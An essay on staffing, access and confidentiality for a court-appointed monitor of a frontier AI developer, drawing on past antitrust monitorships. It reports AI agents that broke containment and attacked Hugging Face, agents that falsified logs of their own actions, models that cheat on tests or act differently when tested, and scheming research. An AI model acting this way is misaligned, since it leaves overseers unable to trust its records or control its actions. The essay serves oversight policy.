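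Apple objected within weeks. Bromwich charged $1,100 an hour and his colleague $1,025, plus a 15% administrative fee, and the bill for the first two weeks came to $138,432. He also asked to interview Apple's top executives and directors immediately. Apple argued that the order required him to review its policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment, and that hourly pay gave him a reason to widen his assignment.

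The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit let the monitoring continue in February 2014, but read the order narrowly. Bromwich could check whether Apple had adequate policies and taught them to its staff, but he could not look for new antitrust violations. In May 2015 the same court rejected Apple's attempt to remove him. It criticized a sworn statement he had supplied for the plaintiffs' side of the dispute, but did not think the statement justified his removal. The monitorship ended that October.

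A lawyer was a reasonable choice for Apple because the evidence was written policies, training sessions and interviews. Very little of the evidence about an AI model's behaviour takes that form. A court can also combine the two approaches. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that Judge Leonie Brinkema, in a separate case over Google's advertising technology, ordered six years of oversight by both a compliance monitor and a technical committee. For an AI developer, this arrangement would let a lawyer handle hearings and disputes while engineers judged the technical evidence.

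### The Microsoft committee

Microsoft's committee began with three members under a November 2002 judgment. Each side chose one expert in software design and programming, and those two chose the third. Microsoft's chronology, *U.S. Antitrust Case*, dates the government's motion to appoint Harry Saal and Franklin Fite to November 21, and the résumé of the third nominee, Edward Stritter, to January 27, 2003. Saal came from the software industry, Fite was a former Microsoft executive, and Stritter was an engineer turned investor. Each had a 30-month term. Datamation's *Stritter Completes Microsoft Overview Committee* described their main responsibility as dealing with competitors' complaints.

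The judgment required Microsoft to disclose its communications protocols, the rules by which Windows computers exchange information with servers, so that competitors could build servers that worked with Windows. Microsoft expected to document the protocols in nine months, but the job turned out to be much larger. The company had never kept systematic records of them, and some of the engineers who understood them had left.

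Through a project called Troika, launched in 2005, the committee's engineers used programs called parsers to check the documentation against real traffic between computers and servers. Reviewers logged thousands of errors and omissions, each as a "technical documentation issue". Microsoft admitted to the judge that it had drastically underestimated the work. Arnao and colleagues recount that the committee reverse-engineered much of the technology, and that Microsoft adopted some of the committee's documentation word for word.

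By 2006 the committee and its staff had grown to 40 people, with a general manager running daily operations and offices near Microsoft's own and in Palo Alto. Microsoft's documentation programme grew from 10 employees to 800 by late 2008, partly because of European antitrust enforcement. In 2006 the parties agreed to extend the protocol provisions by two years, to November 2009, and Microsoft agreed not to oppose the Department of Justice if it asked for another three years. The judgment expired in May 2011.

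Microsoft paid for the committee. If each of the 40 people in 2006 cost $300,000 a year, including offices and equipment, the annual bill would have been about $12 million. This rough estimate suggests how much a three-member committee can grow once it starts checking the evidence itself.

An AI developer's records could be incomplete in similar ways. A monitor might ask which safeguards were active during a test six months earlier and find that nobody had recorded them. Any monitoring team could report that the record was missing, but engineers might be able to reconstruct it from logs and old code.

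### The Google committee

The Google judgment requires a wider range of skills. Members must be experts in some combination of software engineering, information retrieval, artificial intelligence, economics, behavioural science, and data privacy and security.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia also set rules on conflicts of interest. Nobody can join within six months of working for Google or a competitor, or after serving as an expert for either side in the case. Members cannot work for Google or a competitor during their service or for one year afterwards. The court can make exceptions, and the same restrictions apply to staff and consultants. The Microsoft judgment was stricter, requiring a gap of one year before service and two years after it.

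The committee's work extends to generative AI, which Judge Amit Mehta said "plays a significant role in these remedies", PYMNTS reported. For example, Google cannot make phone manufacturers distribute its AI products as a condition of licensing its app store, and approved competitors can use some of Google's search data in their own AI products. These rules concern competition, so the committee has no mandate to examine whether Google's models are safe.

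Setting up the committee has been slow. Mehta appointed the first three members on January 21, 2026: Tammy Savage as chair, Gerry Campbell, and John Abowd, a professor. In February the two sides were still arguing about pay. PYMNTS's *Federal Judge Seeks Clarity on Roles and Pay for Oversight Panel* (2026) reports that the government and the states wanted full-time members with salaries comparable to senior Silicon Valley executives', while Google wanted part-time members on terms closer to those of expert witnesses. Google also proposed one-year appointments, and Mehta asked whether that would reopen the argument about pay less than a year into the job.

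The three members could not start work until March 30 because they first had to agree on contracts covering their services, confidentiality, and protection against legal claims. They then had to create a legal entity, and two of their first hires were a controller and a head of human resources. According to the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ First Status Report on Google’s Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), the members sent Google their first invoices on April 8 and confirmed payment on April 28.

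The remaining seats went to Dirk Bergemann, a Yale professor, and CJ Saretto, an executive at Axiom, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*. But May's (2026) *Google antitrust remedy committee struggling to staff up, US judge says* reported that Mehta said in July the committee was having trouble hiring staff. The members had asked for clearer rules on where they could work afterwards and for protection from having their staff called to testify. The Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026), filed in August, contained agreed proposals on both points, but the two sides were still discussing who would cover legal claims against staff.

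Mehta had given the committee a year to set itself up, so some delay was expected. Still, by October 30 he was "increasingly concerned" about the slow preparation of the remedies (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). The committee was nevertheless producing technical advice by mid-November. It told Mehta that Google could share search results with generative AI companies while blocking "grounding", the use of those results to inform a model's answers (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*).

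The experience suggests that courts can attract good people, but that they may be slow to start. A developer could release several models while its monitor was still negotiating contracts and hiring an accountant.

### Where the people would come from

Few organisations test frontier models for dangerous abilities, and most of them are small. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures how well models complete long tasks on their own. It has a few dozen staff and relies on donations, including about $17 million in 2024 from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund. METR has said it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits.

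Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, specialises in tests for scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding them from the people in charge. It tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024 and worked with OpenAI the following year on ways to train models not to scheme. That experience would be valuable to a monitor, but it would make Apollo an awkward choice to judge whether the training it worked on was effective.

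Governments employ a larger group of experts. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and its job advertisements in 2025 offered up to about £145,000 a year. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a smaller body within the Commerce Department. Both could give a monitor technical advice, but neither could easily serve as the monitor, because the British institute answers to a foreign government and the American center answers to an administration that may have its own policy towards the developer.

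AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, promotes independent audits of AI developers and works on auditing standards. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. AVERI was then seeking $13 million to pay for 14 staff over two years, or about $464,000 per person per year, which is a useful figure for budgeting. AVERI does not plan to carry out audits itself, so it is not a ready-made monitoring team.

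Universities have many more people with relevant knowledge, including specialists in security, biology and safety engineering who have never worked for an AI developer. Professors are useful committee members because they can take leave and return to a secure job. Two of the five members of the Google committee are professors. Fewer academics have trained a model at the scale of OpenAI's, so a committee of professors alone would still depend on engineers from industry.

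Developers also compete for the same engineers. Senior researchers at these companies can earn more than $1 million a year, much of it in shares. A monitor can offer a high salary but no shares in the company it oversees. Its staff would also spend much of their time checking other people's work, and confidentiality would prevent them from publishing most of what they learned.

### Conflicts of interest

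Share ownership is the most obvious conflict of interest. A former OpenAI employee may still own stock worth millions of dollars, and a critical report could reduce its value. A monitor with a stake in a competitor such as Anthropic could profit from a restriction on OpenAI. The Google judgment bans conflicts of interest in general terms but does not specify what members may own. A decree for an AI developer could require everyone on the team to sell any holdings in AI developers before starting, or exclude people who cannot sell.

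Past employment needs a more flexible rule. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Brundage both worked at OpenAI. Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer would remove many of the people best able to oversee one. The Google committee's chair is a former general manager at Microsoft, one of Google's main competitors, according to Shopifreaks' *DOJ names technical committee for Google search remedy* (2026). A decree could require at least a year's gap and prevent former employees from reviewing systems that they or their close colleagues built.

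Future employment may be harder to deal with. An engineer who hopes to join OpenAI next year has a reason to avoid upsetting it, so a ban on moving there makes sense. The proposed list of companies for the Google committee's one-year ban includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek and SpaceXAI. Such a list covers most of the obvious employers for an engineer who specialises in frontier models, though it leaves an economist plenty of others.

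The August proposal offers some flexibility for companies that are not on the list. A person who wants to join one must name the company and the division, and state that the work will not support a competing product. Each side then has five business days to object. A decree for an AI developer could also require that departing engineers be paid during the waiting year, which would make the ban much easier to accept.

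Outside evaluation work can also compromise a monitor's independence. An evaluator that sells tests to a developer has a reason to keep its customer happy. Even an unpaid evaluator usually depends on the developer for early access to models, and the developer can decline to invite it back. A court order would give the monitor a right to access at one developer, but an organisation that also tested models for other developers would still depend on those developers for access. The Google rule avoids this by banning any work for Google or its competitors during service. Such a rule would stop most of METR's or Apollo's normal work if it applied to the whole organisation, so individual staff would probably have to take leave to join the monitor.

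Donors can also have interests in the outcome. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two major funders of AI safety research, were early investors in Anthropic. OpenAI could reasonably ask whether a group that relied on their donations was neutral between the two companies. A judge would want candidates to disclose such funding before appointment, though it does not show that a group's tests are biased.

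### The staff and budget for one developer

Suppose a decree covers one developer's containment during tests, safety checks during major training runs, evaluations before release, and internal use of AI agents. The developer starts about four major training runs a year and releases a new model every two months. The monitor reviews the developer's own evaluations and repeats a sample of them, using computing power that the developer supplies separately. It has enough staff to follow two urgent decisions at once, but no night shift.

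Three full-time members and 27 staff would be a reasonable team for that workload. The costs below are assumptions for 2026 and include salaries, taxes and benefits. They are based on pay high enough to attract experienced engineers but below the top packages at developers.

| Role | People | Cost per person | Yearly cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Committee members | 3 | $900,000 | $2.7 million |
| Machine-learning engineers | 6 | $600,000 | $3.6 million |
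| Evaluation specialists | 5 | $600,000 | $3.0 million |
| Security engineers | 5 | $600,000 | $3.0 million |
| Biosecurity experts | 2 | $400,000 | $0.8 million |
| Safety managers and investigators | 3 | $400,000 | $1.2 million |
| Lawyers | 2 | $400,000 | $0.8 million |
| Management and office staff | 4 | $250,000 | $1.0 million |
| Outside consultants | – | – | $2.0 million |
| Pay for four departing engineers during a one-year job ban | – | $400,000 | $1.6 million |
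| Secure offices, equipment, insurance and travel | – | – | $2.3 million |
| **Total** | **30** | | **$22.0 million** |

Pay is the least certain assumption. If the 16 engineers and evaluation specialists cost $1 million each, the total rises to $28.4 million. At AVERI's planned cost per person, a team of 30 would cost about $14 million. The number of people needed also depends on what the decree requires. A decree limited to containment might need only a dozen people, while one that required the monitor to run every evaluation itself would need far more than 30.

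The budget is within the range of earlier technology monitorships, given the differences in their work. Apple's first two-week bill would come to $3.6 million over a full year, for a small legal team reviewing policies. The rough estimate for Microsoft's 40 people in 2006 was $12 million, at half of what AI engineers might now cost per person. The total is also less than 0.003% of the valuation Florida gave for OpenAI.

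Finding qualified people would be harder than paying them. The team in this example is about twice the size of the one AVERI set out to fund, and 16 of its members need skills that developers are also trying to recruit for. Recruiting one team seems feasible if the monitor borrows staff from universities, security companies and existing evaluators. Recruiting separate teams for four or five developers at once would probably leave few experienced people for independent research and government work.

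### Whether a court order solves the problem

Supporters of a monitorship can reply that a court order addresses both funding and independence, because the developer has to pay the monitor and cannot fire one whose findings it dislikes. A nonprofit that depends on donations and voluntary access has neither protection.

The reply is mostly right about money. Google has funded its committee's start-up costs. But a defendant can still argue for part-time members, shorter terms or lower fees, and each argument takes time. A decree could avoid much of this arguing by fixing pay ranges and the first two years' budget before the judge signs it. Salaries would also weaken Apple's complaint about Bromwich, since a salaried monitor earns nothing extra by extending an investigation.

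The argument that a court-appointed monitor would be independent is less complete. A judge's protection lasts only as long as the appointment, so it does little about conflicts of interest from shares, old friendships or the monitor's next job. It also does nothing to protect the monitor from the plaintiffs. If they approved its staff and budget, as the plaintiffs do in the Google case, attorneys general would have influence over the team examining OpenAI. Elected officials who have sued the company may prefer staff who expect to find violations. It would be safer for the judge to approve the budget as a whole and let the monitor choose its own staff, with objections limited to qualifications and conflicts of interest.

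The Google committee began recruiting only after the court had entered judgment. In a settlement, the parties could find candidates, check them for conflicts of interest and agree on their contracts during negotiations, with the developer paying for this work. The monitor could then start with a core of engineers on the day the judge approved the decree.

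## What the monitor would need to see

Even a well-staffed monitor would need a decree that spelled out what it may examine. A promise of "full access" would be too vague, because people use that phrase for anything from a customer's login to a copy of the model.

### Levels of access

Software security researchers have long classified tests by how much of a system the tester can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applied this classification to AI models and added a new term.

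With black-box access, the tester can only send the model requests and read its answers, much as a customer does. If the model writes working attack code, the tester knows it has that ability, but a refusal shows only that one particular request failed.

Grey-box access also lets a monitor see part of how a model produces an answer. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and many models write out their reasoning before they reply, though developers often hide this reasoning from customers. A monitor who could read the reasoning might find that a model had passed a test by cheating. The probabilities could show how close the model came to giving an answer that it withheld.

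White-box access lets the tester work with the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. The tester can study the model's internal activity, search automatically for requests that make it fail, and train it a little further to check for abilities it doesn't normally display. None of this requires the developer to hand over a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which testers can run any analysis they like on a model but cannot take the weights away.

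Casper and colleagues introduced the term "outside-the-box access" for access to information about how the developer built the model and uses it, such as training data, source code, internal test results and details of deployment. A court's monitor would also want incident logs, records of who approved what, and interviews with staff, because even a tester with the model's complete weights could not learn from them who decided to release it, or why.

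### What queries alone would miss

In January 2024, when outside audits of the leading models relied mostly on queries and short summary documents, Casper and colleagues gave several reasons to distrust the results. A model can receive so many possible requests that testers have to guess which ones matter, and they easily miss rare failures. When a dangerous request fails, testers also cannot tell whether the model itself would have refused or only a filter around it stopped the request, and a filter is easy to switch off. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

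Developers have sometimes argued that verifying an AI system doesn't require access to its source code. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways than source code access, such as testing the system's inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for queries. They are easy to repeat, work on any model however it was built, and put fewer of the developer's secrets at risk. They also show what a system does, whereas an auditor who studies its internals has to infer this. The paper treats queries as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more, so its position is closer to that of Casper and colleagues than the two titles suggest.

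Queries show what a system does only for the version and settings being tested. OpenAI (2026) explained in August that some outside tests of its models' hacking skills use lowered safeguards to measure what the model is capable of rather than how the public version behaves. Both measurements are useful to a monitor, but it would need the developer's configuration records as well as the model's answers to know which one it had made.

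### From one model to the whole company

Two years later, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), from Miles Brundage's institute AVERI, took the argument further and argued that outsiders should assess the company as a whole. It warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the thing it examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. For example, an auditor might approve a well-behaved public chatbot while the company runs a riskier research model internally, or approve a system shortly before the company connects a new tool to it or loosens a filter.

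METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A monitor who tested only OpenAI's public products would not have encountered that model.

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which express how much confidence an audit can justify.

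At the lowest level, a small team spends a few weeks or months on one system. It can query several versions, read the model's reasoning and scores, and switch safety filters on and off, but it sees few internal documents and takes most of the company's statements on trust. It can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out. Brundage and colleagues estimate that this costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and say auditors can already do it.

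The next level takes months and costs $1 million or more. Auditors read samples of training and testing logs, interview staff in several departments, and repeat some of the company's own tests. They can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but they still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them.

The third level removes most of the need for that trust. Auditors stay for years, work with the weights of every model, review major decisions as the company makes them, and may examine anything that worries them. They also track how the company uses its computing power, which could reveal a large undisclosed training run. The fourth level is meant for a company determined to cheat. It borrows from arms control: unannounced inspections, several independent teams, and logs that reveal tampering. Either level could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues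 thought neither was feasible yet, though the third might be by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027 if investment began soon.

The paper describes its cost figures as loose estimates. Its many contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work and influence if audits became standard. But the framework is useful for drafting a decree because it ties each type of access to the errors an auditor could rule out.

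A court-supervised monitor would resemble the third level in its authority, since a decree lasts for years and can give the monitor a right to inspect. But the monitor would lack some of that level's tools, because nobody can yet reliably account for everything a developer does with its computing power. The second level is achievable, but it depends on the developer being honest, which is awkward in a case like California's, where the state accuses the company of misleading the public. Still, the threat of contempt would give the developer a strong reason not to hand over false records.

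### The least access for each decision

A monitor can do some tasks without the deepest access, and each additional type of access gives the developer something else to object to and creates another way for secrets to leak. The table below lists the minimum access a monitor would need to check the main decisions a decree might cover.

| Decision | What the monitor has to verify | Least access needed |
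|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | The required checks came first, and the run matches its description | Training plan, approval records and records of computing power |
| Continue or pause a run | The developer followed the decree's rule after a warning sign | Training logs, test results for each saved version, and queries to those versions |
| Test a dangerous model | The test environment was closed and somebody was watching it | Network settings, permissions, activity logs, alerts and interviews with security staff |
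| Conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability | The testers tried hard enough to find it | Queries with safeguards off, the model's reasoning and the raw results; for the most severe risks, further training of the model on the developer's machines |
| Release a model | The released version is the tested one and has the promised safeguards | Version and configuration records, test results, approval records and queries to the live product |
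| Use a model inside the company | Agents had only the permissions that somebody had approved, and staff responded to alerts | Permission records, activity logs, incident reports and interviews |

Only one of these decisions requires the monitor to work with the weights, and then only for the most severe risks. Most of a decree's requirements would concern what people at the company did, and the company's records are better evidence of that than a model's internals. Developers guard their weights more closely than almost anything else, so a decree would be easier to negotiate if it allowed access to them in only a few situations.

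Containment is the clearest example of why a monitor would need to see more than a model's weights. A team could have spent weeks studying the weights of OpenAI's research model without learning that its agents, which were supposed to be isolated, could reach one another. The team would have had a much better chance of finding this out from the network settings and activity logs.

Records can also be incomplete or selective, so the monitor has to choose which ones to inspect. If a developer ran 200 tests, the monitor should receive the full list and pick its own sample. A developer that picked the sample could leave out its worst results without falsifying anything.

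### A release decision, claim by claim

Suppose a decree requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, the written policy on which abilities trigger which tests, safeguards or pauses. The developer wants to release a new model and sends the monitor a 40-page report containing five claims.

The developer's first claim is that the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack by itself. Its report gives a test score below the framework's threshold. To confirm this, the monitor would need the raw record of every attempt, including abandoned ones, and the ability to repeat a sample of them. A monitor limited to documents would see the score but would not learn that the testers had stopped each attempt after an hour, when a real attacker might let the model work for a week, or that an earlier round of tests had produced a higher score.

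The report also states that the tested model is the one the developer will release. Developers may keep adjusting a model after its main tests, so the monitor would compare the identifier and settings of the tested version with those of the live product. Two different versions could still have the same name. Brundage and colleagues suggest an additional check, in which auditors build a statistical signature of a model's behaviour to confirm that the two versions match.

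To check the developer's claim that its safeguards block dangerous requests, the monitor would need a record of which filters are active in the public product. It would then send its own requests, first with the filters on and then with each one off. An accurate description of a filter might not show that the developer had since disabled it for certain customers.

The fourth claim is that employees have used the model for a month without serious problems. The monitor would check the incident log and the alerts behind it, and talk to people who had worked with the model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed new types of failure that pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used what it had learned to write new evaluations. A monitor who had read only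 the original evaluation results would have had no reason to object.

Finally, the report says that the responsible executives approved the release after reviewing the evidence. The monitor would want dated minutes, the version of the report that the executives read, and interviews with anyone who disagreed. From documents alone, it would see the signatures but might not learn that the head of safety had asked for two more weeks, or that the executives had received the test results an hour before the meeting.

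A monitor with only the documents could confirm that the report covered every test the framework required and that the right people had signed it. But it would have to take all the claims about the model on trust.

Even a monitor with full access could reach the wrong conclusion about a model, because models may behave differently when they are being tested. It is also very difficult to make sure that test results hold much beyond the specific settings of the test, according to Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Since nobody could honestly certify that a model is safe, the monitor should certify only that the developer ran the required tests, reported them accurately and followed its rules.

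### What outsiders have seen so far

Outside evaluators had little access to frontier models at first. Some people described METR's tests of early versions of GPT-4 and Claude as an audit, but METR rejected that description in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. It had worked under a confidentiality agreement, had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and lacked the access an audit would need. Nobody formally expected its findings to affect the decision to release the models.

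METR saw much more when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of a critique by an internal team. It also answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. The critique was probably the most valuable item, because METR could compare the company's public conclusions with the doubts of people who knew its systems well. A court's monitor should routinely ask for such critiques. But Anthropic selected the material, and METR had no independent way to find out what else existed.

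Other developers have invited outside tests too. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence for claims about its models' abilities and safeguards. That purpose is narrower than a monitor's, since the company decides which claims to make.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best evidence of what outsiders can do inside a frontier developer after something goes wrong. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August 2026. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The analysis used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

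OpenAI had planned for the investigation to last only two days. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and eventually provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR used the additional data to correct at least one misunderstanding. It had thought a word in the agents' messages referred to a stage of a joint project, but discovered on its last visit that the word was an agent's name. If the investigation had ended on schedule, METR would have published a less accurate account.

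The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and had cut off even its own researchers' access. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented anyone outside the company from testing how the model would have behaved in other circumstances. A decree could require the developer to preserve any model involved in an incident and let the monitor test it in a secure environment. METR also could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request each dataset.

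METR and OpenAI agreed on a narrow scope of seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. They excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation and its plans to fix the problems. METR also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. A monitor would care most about these topics, because they determine whether the same thing is likely to happen again.

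OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's published report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It let METR quote the agents' reasoning directly only 30 times, although METR's private report to the company had more than 100 excerpts. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. A commenter on a LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes.

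METR estimated it had seen a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the agents' main message board. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. METR found only small, obvious cases but could not rule out others. A monitor therefore could not assume a log was accurate just because no employee had altered it.

There was also far too much material for three people to read. METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. These agents made mistakes, some of which METR took a while to notice. Copies of the same model had also taken part in the attack, and METR said it could not rule out that its AI assistants had lied. A monitor would need similar help to read millions of pages, so it should have the right to use another company's model.

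METR also admitted that its dependence on good relationships with developers influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. It worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in the future. METR still stands by its substantive conclusions.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants much deeper investigations, in which outsiders would find out whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, compared with the six days it had at OpenAI.

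### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Altman soon endorsed the idea for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor whom a developer voluntarily gives a standing place there. Embedding evaluators would solve one of METR's problems, because they would already be inside the company when something went wrong.

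Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They will be able to observe training, speak with staff, and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This may be more access than any outsider has had before. But an employee's access is an ambiguous standard, because a new engineer and the head of security have access to very different things. A decree would be clearer if it named the systems and records the monitor could examine, or gave the monitor the same access as the company's safety and security leaders.

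Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic has also announced employee-like access for a team from METR and early discussions with several other organisations.

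OpenAI has been slower to name its outside assessors. In October it said it was finalising contracts with them and would announce details within weeks, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). By then it had dismissed three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information.

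Whichever account is right, the dispute could make other employees cautious about talking to outsiders. Balesni said his former colleagues were afraid to speak. Interviews are the best way to discover a disagreement that nobody wrote down, so a decree should state that employees may talk to the monitor without the company's permission, and it should forbid the company from punishing them for it.

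The terms of embedded access were still under negotiation in October. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Under one proposal, the developer's employees would watch the evaluators work. Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not seek approval over whole reports.

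Having a company observer present might protect trade secrets, but it would also make interviews less candid. An engineer who thinks a test was careless is unlikely to say so while a manager is listening. Under a decree, the monitor could accept an observer when handling sensitive files but insist on speaking to staff alone.

The commitments are useful even if a court never appoints a monitor, because they weaken the argument that outsiders cannot work safely inside a developer. If Anthropic can give METR and Faculty an employee's view of its training, OpenAI will find it harder to tell a judge that similar access is impossible. But the access is voluntary, so a developer can narrow it just as an evaluator begins to find something embarrassing.

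### California's subpoena

California says it received very little information from OpenAI, even though it had legal authority to demand it. Less than two months before it sued, the state subpoenaed the company about security incidents involving its models. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry that began with the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said at the time that it looked forward to providing information about the incident and the steps it had taken, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

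The California Attorney General alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The messages allegedly contained only high-level descriptions of selected incidents. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI denies being secretive. Its spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and would continue to share information with the Attorney General's office. The statement does not address what OpenAI withheld from the state, and no court has decided whether the company's answers were adequate.

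If the allegation is true, METR learned far more from six days as a guest than California did from its subpoenas. But METR had agreed to let OpenAI redact its report, while anything OpenAI gave the state could become evidence against the company. A company's lawyers would advise it to give an opponent as little as the law allows. A neutral monitor might get better cooperation than the state, especially if the decree limited what the plaintiffs could do with the monitor's raw material.

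A subpoena is also poorly suited to this task. The state can use one to get existing records, but normally not to run tests on a model or sit in on a release decision. If the company resists, the state generally has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 incidents, but a summary like this establishes little. As International Business Times UK points out, these are cases that OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state would need the log for each case to tell a harmless error from a serious escape, and a list complete enough to show that OpenAI had left none out.

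A decree could list the records the developer must produce, set deadlines, and require the developer to explain each redaction to the monitor. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. A decree could apply the same principle to specific claims, for example by treating a required test as not completed if the developer would not show the monitor the raw results.

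## Keeping secrets while reporting to the court

A monitor with that much access would hold some of the company's most sensitive information, and its job is to report its findings to outsiders. A decree therefore has to specify who may see which information. A general promise of confidentiality would not be enough, because disclosing different kinds of information could hurt different people.

### Five kinds of sensitive material

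Trade secrets are the most familiar kind of secret. A developer's training methods, choice of data and product plans are valuable because competitors don't know them, and they lose their legal protection once they become public. Disclosure would mainly hurt the developer and its investors. Companies tend to use the term broadly, so a monitor should expect a developer to claim that almost everything about its testing is a trade secret.

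A leak of model weights would endanger the public as well as the developer. The developer could not recall a leaked copy, and anyone who had one could run the model without the developer's filters, train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and pass it on.

Dangerous technical findings include an unrepaired gap in a test environment, a request that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, and an answer that would help someone make a pathogen. Disclosing them would likely harm people outside the company. A gap becomes fairly harmless once the developer has closed it, but instructions for making a pathogen could stay dangerous for decades. These findings may have no commercial value, so a decree that protected only trade secrets would not cover them.

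Legal privilege lets a company withhold its confidential communications with its lawyers. If the company shows them to an outsider, it may lose the right to withhold them from anyone else, which would hurt it in other lawsuits. In *McKesson HBOC v. Superior Court* (2004), a California appeals court held that a company had given up its privilege over an internal report by sharing it with federal authorities, even though they had agreed to keep it confidential. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a monitor could read a network log without reading the lawyers' memo about it.

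User data is sensitive because conversations with a chatbot can reveal people's illnesses, family problems and finances. A leak would harm users, who have no part in the lawsuit. Removing names helps only partly, since people often mention where they live or work.

### The tools for protecting it

A protective order is a court order that limits who may see sensitive material and what they may do with it. It usually sorts documents into tiers, and only outside lawyers and experts may read the top tier. Anyone who breaks the order risks being held in contempt of court. This threat works fairly well for trade secrets, but if someone leaked a model's weights, punishing them would not undo the leak.

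When a judge needs to read sensitive material, a party can ask to file it under seal, which keeps it off the public record. A California judge may seal a record only after finding that an overriding interest outweighs the public's right of access, that disclosure would probably damage that interest, and that nothing less restrictive would protect it. This standard would easily cover a working method of attack but not an embarrassing email.

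Sealing could be harder in Florida. The state's Sunshine in Litigation Act bars courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard, which it defines as something that has caused injury and is likely to cause more. The act protects trade secrets only if they are unrelated to the hazard. A newspaper could argue that an AI agent with a record of breaking into other people's computers fits the definition.

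On-site review avoids creating a second copy. The monitor reads the material at the developer's office, on the developer's computers, and takes away only notes. This is the only sensible arrangement for weights, and it also suits dangerous findings and user data. But the developer can record which files the monitor opens and use those records to guess what the monitor suspects. A decree could require the developer to keep the records from the managers and lawyers who deal with the monitor.

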